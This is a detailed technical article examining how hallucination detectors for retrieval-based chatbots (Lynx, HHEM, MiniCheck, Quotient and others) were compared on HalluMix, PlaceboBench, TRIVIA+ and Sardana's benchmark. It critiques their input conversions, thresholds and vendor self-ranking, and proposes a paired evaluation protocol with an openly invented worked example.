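The researchers don't report the task setting they used for Azure, so readers can't tell from "optional" whether the service used a question. They also don't name the language model they used to run Ragas, although Ragas' scores depend on it.

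The row for Quotient's own detector is harder to check. According to *quotientai*, the page for Quotient AI's software package, hallucination detection runs on "the model output, input, and documents". The sample code also fills in the user's question, the earlier messages and the developer's instructions. HalluMix may have used a version that read only the documents and the response, or it may have left the other fields empty. In the second case, the detector had less information than a customer would normally supply.

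#### MiniCheck's "list of documents"

The MiniCheck row needs the most care because the `docs` list in MiniCheck's own software only pairs each document with one claim. The row could describe the Guardrails wrapper, which accepts several contexts for one response, or it could come from a misreading of `docs`.

Emery and colleagues flagged a response if even one of its sentences failed MiniCheck. They probably gave MiniCheck the chunks separately, since they name only Lynx and HHEM as detectors that needed a single text, but they don't explain how they combined its verdicts on the chunks.

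The results make it unlikely that the researchers mistakenly paired the only sentence of each inference example with the first chunk in its list. A supported example typically has one relevant chunk and ten irrelevant ones in random order, so with that pairing MiniCheck would have received the evidence only about once in eleven tries. It would have flagged about 91% of the supported examples, for an accuracy of about 0.55. Its actual accuracy on the six inference datasets was between 0.85 and 0.97, so it must usually have received the right chunk with each sentence.

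That leaves either reading the chunks separately and using the result from the best-scoring one, or reading them all together. The choice matters most for long summaries. A sentence that combines two findings from a scientific paper would fail under separate reading if the findings were in different chunks.

#### The conversions

Lynx and HHEM got all the chunks as one text, with a blank line between chunks. This text differed from the original document because the researchers had already shuffled the chunks and, in supported examples, mixed in irrelevant ones.

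Detectors that required a question received "None" in its place when an example had no applicable question, which was presumably the case for all the inference and summarization examples. The question-answering examples originally had questions, but the published dataset has no question field, and the paper is unclear about whether Lynx and Ragas received the original questions.

### Results

The thresholds differed in strictness, at 0.5 for HHEM and Google and 1 for Ragas. The last column of the table can be calculated from recall, precision and the fact that half of the examples are hallucinated.

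| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall | Supported responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 0.821 | 0.840 | 0.764 | 0.932 | 29% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.808 | 0.832 | 0.744 | 0.944 | 32% |
| Lynx 8B | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.754 | 0.919 | 30% |
| Ragas | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.719 | 0.950 | 37% |
| Azure, without 304 long examples | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.795 | 22% |
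| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.749 | 0.771 | 0.715 | 0.836 | 33% |
| Google | 0.727 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.915 | 45% |

False alarms outnumber misses for every detector. Google's detector missed fewer than 9% of the hallucinated responses but flagged 45% of the supported ones. A company that used any of these detectors to block unsupported responses, with the same settings and on similar data, would also block at least a fifth of its supported responses.

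The detectors differ in accuracy much more on each kind of data than overall. The figures below are unweighted averages of accuracy across the individual sources.

| Detector | Inference | Question answering | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Lynx 8B | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Ragas | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Azure | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
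| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

MiniCheck scores 20 points higher than Lynx on inference and 14 points lower on summaries. Their overall accuracy is the same only because the benchmark gives its three kinds of data about equal weight. The overall ranking is therefore of little use to a shop whose chatbot writes long summaries.

### Long text and short text

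Emery and colleagues attribute the split to the form of the input. In their account, Lynx and HHEM do well on long content because they read the context as continuous text, which preserves the connections between sentences. MiniCheck and Quotient's detector do well on short content because they check each sentence precisely, but they lose those connections when the text is long.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Lynx averaged 0.93 on the three sources with the longest documents (arXiv, GovReport and PubMed) but only about 0.73 on altlex and XSum, where the summary is a single sentence. HHEM averaged 0.91 on the three long sources, compared with 0.61 for Quotient's detector and 0.56 for MiniCheck.

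Other results don't fit. Lynx ranked first on question answering, where the contexts and responses are short by the researchers' own measure. They note that Lynx drops from third place to fifth overall when they exclude summaries, but this drop comes entirely from the inference data.

The shuffling also weakens the argument about continuous text. Joining shuffled chunks does not restore the original document's order, so Lynx and HHEM could not follow its reasoning from one chunk to the next. Sentences within each chunk were still in order, but a detector that read one chunk at a time would have had that advantage too. Lynx and HHEM did have the advantages of using evidence from several chunks at once and processing the whole response instead of isolated sentences.

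The long summaries may also have been an easy test. Every hallucinated one describes an unrelated document, so a detector could succeed by noticing the change of subject. Results on other long texts don't suggest that Lynx or HHEM-2.1-Open is strong on long text in general. Patronus AI's *Lynx 2.0 Guide* reports an accuracy of 61.0% for the same version of Lynx on QuALITY, which the company added to test long contexts. QuALITY was hard for other models too, with GPT-4o mini scoring 59.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.3%. HHEM-2.1-Open caught few hallucinations in the longer RAGTruth premises and interviews that Vectara tested.

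#### One failed sentence

With both MiniCheck and Quotient's detector, a whole response counted as hallucinated if one sentence failed. This rule may explain much of the difference on long summaries.

Emery and colleagues report that both detectors had a recall close to 1 on summaries. If recall is 1 and half the examples are hallucinated, MiniCheck's accuracy on each source implies that it passed about 18% of supported summaries for arXiv, 16% for PubMed and 2% for GovReport. If MiniCheck wrongly flagged 10% of supported sentences, which is about its error rate on the inference data, and its errors were independent, it would pass only 35% of supported ten-sentence summaries and 12% of supported twenty-sentence summaries. Such low figures could therefore arise without any loss of context, although GovReport's 2% would require a higher error rate or very long summaries.

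Google's service offers a partial check, because it also works by sentence but does not fail a response for one bad sentence.

| Detector | Context | Part of the response judged | When it flags the response | Average accuracy on the three long sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | probably separate chunks | sentence | any sentence fails | 0.56 |
| Quotient Detections | list | sentence | any sentence fails | 0.61 |
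| Ragas | list | claim | any claim fails | 0.70 |
| Google | list | sentence | support score below 0.5 | 0.77 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | joined text | whole response | score below 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Lynx 8B | joined text | whole response | verdict of FAIL | 0.93 |

Azure is missing from this table because its bug with responses over 750 characters may have determined its results on these sources.

The three detectors with the strictest rule have the three lowest accuracies. But the two that read joined text have the highest, so the table also fits the researchers' account. Google's accuracy falls between them, which suggests that both the rule and the input form could matter, though it varied widely, from 0.63 on arXiv to 0.88 on GovReport. The six detectors also differ in their underlying models and training. With so many differences and so few detectors, nobody can isolate the effect of input form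 from these results.

### Irrelevant chunks in one class only

Adding noise only to supported examples makes the size of the context a clue to the label. A hallucinated inference example usually has one chunk, while a supported one has eleven. A program that marked a response as supported whenever its context had more than ten chunks would get nearly all the inference examples right without reading the text. The clue is much weaker for a long report that already fills dozens of chunks.

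HalluMix was new, so none of the seven detectors could have learned to rely on its chunk counts. This is a risk for detectors trained on HalluMix, however, because a classifier could get an excellent score on the test examples just by counting chunks.

If MiniCheck processed the chunks separately, the noise could only have helped it, because any accidental pass on a supported example counts as a correct verdict. Lynx and HHEM processed the chunks together, so the same noise could have hurt them.

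The damage to joint readers should be greatest on inference data, where ten of the eleven chunks are irrelevant. Lynx had its lowest accuracy there, 0.70, and the published figures show that many of its errors were false alarms. Lynx missed 8.1% of all hallucinated examples. Inference data supplies about a third of the examples, so even if every miss was there, Lynx missed only about 24% of the hallucinated inference examples. It must then have wrongly flagged at least 35% of the supported ones to have an accuracy of 0.70.

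Noise alone may not explain these false alarms. Lynx scored 0.89 on SQuAD, where irrelevant chunks should also make up most of a supported example because the original contexts are single paragraphs. Noise may be harmful only in combination with something else, such as a type of response that was rare in Lynx's training data.

#### How long the contexts really were

The researchers report average document lengths of 88 tokens for inference, 167 for question answering and 439 for summarization. These are probably averages per chunk, not per whole context. Azure could not process 304 examples, probably because they exceeded its limit of 55,000 characters, or roughly 12,000 tokens. If all 304 exceeded it, they alone would bring the average across all 6,500 examples to at least 560 tokens, more than any of the three reported averages.

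If this is right, Lynx and HHEM received long inputs even for the supposedly short inference examples, because ten chunks of 88 tokens would add 880 tokens to a premise that might be one sentence long.

The noise could also distort comparisons of accuracy by length. Emery and colleagues plot each detector's accuracy against content length but don't specify which text they measured. If they grouped examples by the length of the whole context, the shortest examples would be mostly hallucinated, and the longer ones would include more supported examples. A detector that flags 95% of hallucinated responses and 30% of supported ones at every length would have an accuracy of 0.925 in a group that was nine-tenths hallucinated and 0.725 in a group that was nine-tenths supported. It would appear to do worse on long text even though length had no effect on it. The results for individual sources avoid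 this problem if each source has equal numbers of both labels.

### Training data

Each of the three specialized detectors did best on the kind of data that dominated its training. Most of the examples that Bespoke Labs used to train MiniCheck came from the inference dataset ANLI, and MiniCheck has the highest accuracy of the seven on inference. Lynx was trained mainly on question answering and leads there. HHEM was trained largely on summaries and does best on them. Training data is a simpler explanation for much of the table than input form, but it doesn't explain Lynx's strong results on summaries.

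RAGTruth includes summaries, but Ravi and colleagues probably used only its question-answering part, both in HaluBench and to train Lynx. According to *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), an evaluation on the same data, RAGTruth divides its test responses evenly among its three tasks, and the 900 in HaluBench are exactly a third of the total. Ravi and colleagues also list summarization and natural language inference as future work. Lynx was therefore about equally unprepared for both, but it scored 0.84 on summaries and 0.70 on inference.

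#### DROP and PubMedQA

Lynx was trained on data from DROP and PubMedQA, which are also sources for HalluMix. The two datasets supplied half of the original Lynx's training examples, and Patronus AI lists both among the sources for version 1.1, the version tested in HalluMix. Emery and colleagues warn generally that some detectors may have trained on HalluMix's sources, but they don't mention this overlap.

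| Source | In Lynx's training | Lynx | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | yes | 0.928 | 0.670 (HHEM) |
| DROP | yes | 0.878 | 0.806 (Quotient) |
| NarrativeQA | not listed | 0.916 | 0.886 (Quotient) |
| SQuAD 2.0 | not listed | 0.890 | 0.920 (Quotient) |
| Dolly | not listed | 0.826 | 0.880 (Quotient) |

Without PubMedQA and DROP, Lynx's average on question answering would be 0.88 and Quotient's would be 0.90, so Lynx would lose its lead.

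Lynx could have gained its unusually large 26-point lead on PubMedQA without memorizing any answers. PubMedQA's full answers are the conclusions of medical abstracts, and the contexts are the rest of those abstracts. A conclusion often interprets the results instead of restating them, so a strict detector may flag it. Lynx's training data included unaltered PubMedQA answers labelled faithful, so it could have learned how much interpretation counts as faithful in this dataset, while the other detectors had to apply their own standards.

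Training on the same dataset can't explain everything either. Patronus AI compares version 1.1 with Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model of the same size and family.

| Dataset | In Lynx's listed training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Lynx 8B, version 1.1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | yes | 80.5% | 88.9% | 8.4 |
| DROP | yes | 65.3% | 77.8% | 12.5 |
| BUMP | no | 64.2% | 75.0% | 10.8 |
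| QuALITY | no | 54.6% | 61.0% | 6.4 |

Lynx gained almost as much on BUMP and QuALITY as on PubMedQA and DROP, so it seems to have learned something general about the task in training. The general model's 80.5% accuracy on PubMedQA was also much higher than the 54% to 67% that the other six detectors scored on HalluMix's version. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different wrong answers, but it suggests that the other detectors' strictness contributed to Lynx's lead.

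### The missing question

Lynx expects a question, but the inference examples and the summaries had none, so "None" was entered instead. This does not by itself make Lynx flag good responses, because its average of 0.93 on the three long sources means that it passed at least 85% of the supported summaries there. "None" may still have contributed to Lynx's weak results on inference in combination with the noise or the very short responses.

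If the researchers supplied the original questions for the question-answering examples, the questions could have contributed to Lynx's high scores there. They would probably have helped only modestly, because the researchers had already turned single-word answers into full sentences.

### Which rankings hold up

The ranking of the top detectors depends on small choices about which datasets to include and how to weight them. Here are the overall accuracies as published, then with equal weight for each of the three kinds of data, and then with equal weights but without DROP and PubMedQA.

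| Detector | Published | Equal weights | Equal weights, without DROP and PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 0.821 | 0.807 | 0.831 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.808 | 0.791 | 0.815 |
| Lynx 8B | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.807 |
| Ragas | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.808 |
| Azure | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.802 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.799 |
| Google | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.769 |

Lynx ranks first in the middle column and fourth in the last. Quotient's detector is first or a close second throughout, which is a good result even allowing for the company testing its own product. But its published lead of 1.3 points is too small to be conclusive, given the unequal thresholds and the one-sided noise.

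HHEM and Google take the last two places in every column. HHEM's ranking applies only to joined, shuffled text. Google's ranking depends on the threshold. It had many false alarms and few misses, which suggests that a threshold below 0.5 would have raised its accuracy. The researchers don't report its AUROC, which would show how well it ranks responses.

The largest gaps are more reliable, because sampling error could not plausibly account for differences of 20 or 30 points. With these inputs and rules, MiniCheck was clearly better than Lynx on inference data, and Lynx and HHEM were clearly better than MiniCheck and Quotient's detector at telling a long summary of the source text from a summary of something else. The causes of these gaps are still unknown.

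Emery and colleagues also conclude that specialized detectors don't generally beat general-purpose language models with a good prompt. HalluMix alone is weak evidence for this, since MiniCheck and Lynx both beat Ragas. However, Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on other retrieval-based benchmarks, including TRIVIA+, where a basic language model judge was competitive with specialized detectors. The fine-tuned judge in SIRIN did beat GPT-5.4-mini without fine-tuning on RAGTruth, but the judge had trained on that kind of data. A specialized detector may have an advantage mainly when its training resembles the task.

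Since the comparison, Databricks has bought Quotient AI, as Mitchell reported in March 2026 in *Databricks debuts Genie Code & snaps up Quotient AI*. The company behind Lynx, the detector by Ravi and colleagues, has retired it as a product. Rerunning the open models in the following tests could still settle most of the disputed points, because each test changes one thing and keeps the examples the same.

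| Test | What the result would reveal |
|---|---|
| Run every detector without the irrelevant chunks, then with ten in both classes | how much the noise hurt Lynx and HHEM, and whether it helped MiniCheck |
| Run MiniCheck on each chunk separately, then on the joined text | the effect of input form for one model |
| Run HHEM on the whole summary, then on each of its sentences | whether judging isolated sentences causes the false alarms |
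| Flag a summary when half of MiniCheck's sentences fail instead of one | how much the strict rule lowered its accuracy |
| Give Lynx the original question, then "None", for the same answers | whether Lynx needed the question |
| Restore the original order of the chunks for Lynx and HHEM | whether continuous text helps them |
| Change one fact in a correct summary instead of swapping the whole summary | whether Lynx and HHEM can find small errors in long text |

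The change to MiniCheck's rule would be the easiest to test, because it needs no new runs if the researchers kept the verdicts on individual sentences. The change to the summaries would take the most work, because someone would have to write and check the altered versions, but it would be the most useful to a shop. A chatbot rarely summarizes the wrong document and is much more likely to get one return period wrong in an otherwise accurate answer.

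## How to compare detectors that take different inputs

HalluMix converted its examples to suit each detector, and its published results don't separate the effect of those conversions from the quality of the detectors. A researcher can avoid this problem with either of two designs. A *common format* gives every detector the same fields, such as the joined passages and the whole response. With *native formats*, each detector runs as its maker documents it, so Lynx gets the question and MiniCheck gets one sentence at a time.

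### Common and native formats

Testing detectors on inputs in a common format shows which one does best with the same information. This is useful for a shop whose logs contain only passages and responses, because no detector could use the question.

The best objection to this design is that any input format favors some detectors. HHEM takes joined passages and a whole response, but with that input Lynx would be missing the question, and MiniCheck would get several sentences when it is designed for one. The ranking would partly measure how close each detector's usual input is to the chosen format.

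Testing each detector in its native input format shows which one works best for a developer who follows the instructions. The strongest objection to this method is that it doesn't show why one detector does better than another. If Lynx beats HHEM, the reason could be that Lynx is a better model or that it received the question and HHEM didn't. Documentation also leaves some choices to the tester, who may make them more skillfully for some tools than for others.

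### Sardana's benchmark

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, from March 2025, is close to the native design. Sardana ran five detectors at their recommended default settings.

| Detector | Context and question | Output |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | both in the premise | score from 0 to 1 |
| Lynx 70B | separate fields | PASS or FAIL |
| Prometheus 2 | both in one instruction, plus a scoring rubric | grade from 1 to 5 |
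| Language model judge | separate fields | grade from 1 to 5 |
| TLM | both in a RAG prompt | score from 0 to 1 |

Prometheus 2 is an open language model fine-tuned to grade text against written criteria. Sardana adapted those criteria to each dataset, which the other detectors' formats did not require.

TLM was among the best detectors on all six datasets. It led on CovidQA and DROP, and shared the top places with the judge on FinQA and FinanceBench and with Prometheus on PubMedQA and ELI5. No detector did very well on ELI5, which contains simplified explanations. One response compares nitrogen fixation to a magic trick and says the bacteria live on the roots of "plants like corn and wheat", while the plants in the context are leguminous. A detector has to flag the wrong plants without flagging the comparison to a magic trick.

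The comparison between TLM and the judge is the easiest to interpret, because both used GPT-4o mini. HHEM uses a different model and checks only whether the premise supports the answer. The judge is prompted to assess whether the answer is "good and accurate", which is close to the correctness that Sardana's labels record. A table that compares detectors in their native formats can therefore mix different definitions of hallucination.

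Sardana's measure, AUROC, needs no threshold, but the form of a detector's output still affects it. With only five grades, many pairs of responses tie, and AUROC normally counts each tie as half right. A judge that gives nearly everything a 5 will have an AUROC close to 0.5, even if it could distinguish better answers from worse ones on a finer scale.

Sardana left Lynx out of the comparison on four datasets on the grounds that it had been trained on them. This was a sensible precaution, although Ravi and colleagues do not list one of the four, FinanceBench, among Lynx's training datasets. Cleanlab's version of *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* also averages the results, over two datasets for Lynx and six for the other detectors. One of Lynx's two is ELI5, on which every detector did poorly, so Lynx's average is not comparable with the others. A fair average would use the same two datasets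 for every detector.

### PlaceboBench

Blue Guardrails also ran each tool with inputs in roughly that tool's own format. Its benchmark, PlaceboBench, starts from 69 questions that healthcare professionals sent to drug information centers, paired with official documents from the European Medicines Agency. Seven language models answered every question, for a total of 483 responses, and people then marked the unsupported text in them.

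| Tool | Accuracy on whole responses |
|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% |
| AWS | 62.3% |
| Ragas, with GPT-5.2 as the judge | 62.0% |
| Vectara | 53.6% |

The other three tools, from Azure, Google and Bespoke Labs, scored between AWS and Vectara, with Azure tested on only 294 responses.

Blue Guardrails notes that flagging every response would give an accuracy of about 45%, which means that about 45% of the responses contain hallucinations. Passing every response would therefore give an accuracy of about 55%, and Vectara's tool scored below that.

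The choice of thresholds makes these figures harder to interpret. For AWS, Ragas and Vectara, the company tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1, apparently on the same responses it used for the final scores. Tuning on the test data inflates a detector's score, because some of the improvement comes from chance features of those responses.

But choosing a detector's threshold to maximize F1 can also lower its reported accuracy. If 45% of responses are hallucinated, a detector with random scores gets its best F1, 0.62, by flagging everything, and its accuracy is then 45%. A weak but useful detector may also end up with a threshold that flags too much. The three tools might have had higher accuracies if the company had tuned for accuracy.

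Small differences in accuracy between the tools are weak evidence that one is better. If the 483 responses were independent, the margin of error for an accuracy of 62% would be about 4 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because each question has seven responses. The 62.0% reported for Ragas doesn't match any whole number of correct verdicts out of 483 (299 gives 61.9% and 300 gives 62.1%). Ragas may have failed to give a verdict on a response or two, or the figure may contain a rounding error.

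Azure, Google and MiniCheck had F1 scores of 22% to 24% for marking the unsupported text itself, compared with 92.3% for the company's own detector. Part of this gap could come from differences in the unit of text each tool checks, since MiniCheck can only mark whole sentences.

### TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues (May 2026) come closer to a common format. Three of their five detectors are versions of one language model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reads the article, question and answer. One version has a fixed prompt, another adds three examples that the judge had got wrong, and the third uses a prompt improved by an automatic tool. The fourth detector is a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training data. The fifth, SelfCheckGPT, compares the response with three newly generated answers.

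The four benchmarks differ in where their hallucinations come from. For HaluEval, researchers told GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers. The hallucinations in RAGTruth, Dolly and TRIVIA+ are mistakes that language models made without being told to. The table gives F1 first and AUROC second. Claude wrote the fresh answers that SelfCheckGPT uses here.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
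|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.671 / 0.871 | not run | 0.663 / 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 / 0.906 | 0.346 / 0.586 | 0.667 / 0.733 | 0.675 / 0.795 |
| Judge, fixed prompt | 0.825 / 0.815 | 0.617 / 0.825 | 0.651 / 0.692 | 0.694 / 0.766 |
| Judge, with examples | 0.828 / 0.814 | 0.628 / 0.836 | 0.646 / 0.660 | 0.692 / 0.764 |
| Judge, improved prompt | 0.843 / 0.832 | 0.538 / 0.800 | 0.645 / 0.646 | 0.670 / 0.743 |

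Every detector has an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on the other three benchmarks. The fine-tuned model scores almost perfectly on HaluEval, probably because answers written to be wrong have a recognizable style. On TRIVIA+, the judge with the fixed prompt has a slightly higher F1 than the fine-tuned model.

However, the F1 scores exaggerate the contrast, because F1 falls when hallucinations are rarer. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about 18% of RAGTruth's test answers (calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy). The judge with the fixed prompt performed about equally well on both. It caught 87% of hallucinations on HaluEval and 86% on RAGTruth, and wrongly flagged about 24% of supported answers on HaluEval and 20% on RAGTruth. Its F1 still fell from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth.

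AUROC isn't affected by how rare hallucinations are, so a drop in AUROC means worse detection. It drops for the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT, and for every detector on Dolly and TRIVIA+. Dolly has only 100 answers, so its figures are less certain.

The same problem affects the results by context length. The judge's F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.722 for medium contexts (1,000 to 5,000 characters) and 0.621 for longer ones. But 37% of the answers with medium contexts were hallucinated, compared with 28% of those with long contexts. If the judge's error rates were the same at both lengths, the difference in hallucination rates alone would lower its F1 from about 0.71 to 0.64. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell much further, from 0.702 to 0.504, so length probably did affect its performance.

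Chen and colleagues also chose thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model on the test data, and acknowledge that this may make their F1 scores optimistic. The judge returns only a verdict, so it has no threshold to tune, which makes its strong results on TRIVIA+ more impressive.

The researchers also tested ReDeEP, a detector that uses the internal attention of a Llama 2 model. It ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ test responses, depending on model size. The researchers gave those responses a score of 0.5 and kept them in the results. This keeps a detector from improving its result by skipping hard examples, but it makes the final figure depend partly on an arbitrary number.

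### Companies that rank their own detectors

Quotient AI ranked its own detector first on HalluMix, and Blue Guardrails ranked its own first on PlaceboBench. Cleanlab's detector, TLM, was at or near the top throughout Sardana's benchmark. The code for that benchmark is in Cleanlab's repository, and the version on Cleanlab's site lists an additional author, Jonas Mueller, who co-wrote the first paper on TLM's method. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* names two of the company's own offerings as the top performers.

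This pattern can arise without anyone reporting false numbers. A company may build its detector and its benchmark around the same idea of what counts as a hallucination. It also knows how to configure its own product but has to learn its competitors' tools from their documentation. And companies may publish mainly the tests they win. Publishing only wins would produce this pattern even if all the detectors were equally good.

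Each of the three comparisons left out the other two companies' detectors, so the wins don't contradict each other or show which of the three detectors is best.

The detector's largest lead is 32 points, on PlaceboBench. That is far too large to be chance, but it would be more convincing on data the company had not created. RAGTruth's annotators often disagreed about which words to mark, so an F1 of 92.3% for marking text suggests that the detector follows the annotators' rules very closely or that errors in PlaceboBench are unusually clear-cut. This comparison is rough because agreement and F1 are different measures.

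When a company runs a benchmark, its ranking of other companies' tools is somewhat better evidence than its ranking of its own, because it has less reason to favour one rival over another. Ragas scored higher than Vectara's detector on both HalluMix and PlaceboBench. But the second result doesn't cleanly replicate the first, because HalluMix tested Vectara's open HHEM model and PlaceboBench tested its commercial service.

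### What a shared interface standardizes

Software can make it easier to run several detectors, but it may hide differences that matter in a comparison. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library provides a common way to run guardrails, which are programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs and include hallucination detectors. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that the library handles the processing before and after each model runs, so a developer can switch guardrails by changing the guardrail's name and any required parameters.

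The library mainly standardizes the output. According to its *Types* page, every guardrail returns the same object, with fields that include `valid` (true or false), a score, an explanation and a list of flagged spans. Guardrails can leave some fields empty. For example, those that return only a verdict leave the score empty, according to *Taxonomy*.

For example, according to the library's *Bedrock Guardrails* page, the shared `score` field is 1 if AWS intervened and 0 if it did not, so it holds neither the grounding score nor the relevance score. The details are still available in the `extra` and `raw` fields, but code written for the common fields would ignore them.

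An AWS guardrail can also block text for reasons unrelated to hallucination, such as a phone number or a banned word. If a researcher leaves those filters on, a response blocked for its phone number will look like a detected hallucination.

A bigger problem is that the library's call to AWS takes one string, with no separate fields for the source and the question that AWS's grounding check needs. The call also treats the string as a user's message unless the developer changes a setting. A developer could therefore get a valid-looking result without a proper grounding check.

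Another guardrail in the same library, IBM's Granite Guardian, does accept a list of documents and a separate response, according to *GraniteGuardian*. It answers yes or no to a criterion that the developer writes, and the library treats "yes" as a violation. If the developer writes "The documents support the response" instead of "The response contains unsupported claims", every verdict will be reversed.

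The library has a better rule for published scores in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, which treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. It separately marks when a detector was trained on the test dataset. But the rule doesn't mention input fields, so two runs of Lynx, one with the question and one without, could count as comparable unless someone recorded the difference under the test software.

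### A protocol for three detectors

Suppose the shop wants to compare three detectors on 1,200 of its chatbot's responses. It uses 400 to choose thresholds and the other 800, half of them hallucinated, to test the detectors. It keeps all responses to the same question in the same set.

| Detector | Native format |
|---|---|
| A | joined passages and the whole response |
| B | joined passages, the question and the whole response |
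| C | each passage with each sentence; one failed sentence flags the response |

The common format is the joined passages and the whole response, with "None" in B's question field. The comparison then has six steps.

1. Write down the definition before running anything. The shop chooses groundedness, with any unsupported claim making a response hallucinated, and labels the responses by that rule.
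2. Run every detector in both formats, and check some converted examples by hand. Even official examples can contain mistakes. In a sample from KRLabsOrg, the group behind LettuceDetect, the marked text ends at character 71 of an answer that is only 61 characters long.
3. Change one input at a time to find out which difference between the formats matters.
4. Choose a threshold for each detector in each format, using only the 400 responses set aside. A change of format can shift all of a detector's scores, so an old threshold may no longer fit. Tune for the same measure that the report will use.
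5. Report coverage, with a rule for missing verdicts fixed in advance.
6. Report a confidence interval for each difference between two runs, calculated from the same responses.

The following accuracies are invented for an example in which every detector returned a verdict for all 800 test responses. Of these responses, 160 are fragments such as "Yes" or "14 days", and 640 are full sentences.

| Detector | Common format | Native formats | Native formats, full sentences only |
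|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A ranks first in the common format and last in native formats, although its input and accuracy are the same in both. On full-sentence answers, C ranks first and B ranks last. A shop whose chatbot always answers in full sentences would choose a different detector from a shop whose chatbot often answers "Yes".

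#### Finding the cause

B's two formats differ only in the question, so the question must account for B's gain of 8 points, or 64 responses. If 58 of those 64 responses are fragments, the question matters a lot for short answers and very little for the rest.

C's formats differ in two ways, so the shop has to run all four combinations.

| C receives | Passages separately | Passages joined |
|---|---|---|
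| One sentence at a time | 0.82 (native) | 0.83 |
| The whole response | 0.70 | 0.72 (common) |

Splitting the response into sentences adds 11 or 12 points, while joining the passages adds only 1 or 2. So C does badly in the common format because it gets the whole response at once. Its best result here comes from a combination that is neither its native format nor the common one, so the input a detector's maker recommends isn't always the best for a particular dataset.

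#### Paired confidence intervals

B leads C by 2 points in native formats, 672 correct verdicts to 656. Both detectors judged the same responses, so only the responses on which one was right and the other wrong affect the difference. Suppose B alone was right on 96 and C alone was right on 80. With b and c for these two counts and n for the number of responses:

- Difference: (b − c) / n = 16 / 800 = 2 points
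- Standard error: √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.66 points
- 95% confidence interval: 2 ± 1.96 × 1.66, or from −1.2 to 5.2 points

The interval includes zero, so the shop can't tell which of the two is better overall.

The same calculation gives a clearer result for the effect of including the question. Suppose B was right only with the question on 72 responses and right only without it on 8. Including the question then raises accuracy by 8 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 10.1. If the shop had wrongly treated the two runs as separate samples of responses, the margin would have been 3.9 points instead of 2.1.

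These formulas assume that the responses are independent. If several responses answer the same question, as in PlaceboBench, the shop can use a bootstrap instead. It randomly draws as many questions as the original test has, with repeats allowed, includes all the responses to each draw, and calculates the difference between the two detectors. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval.
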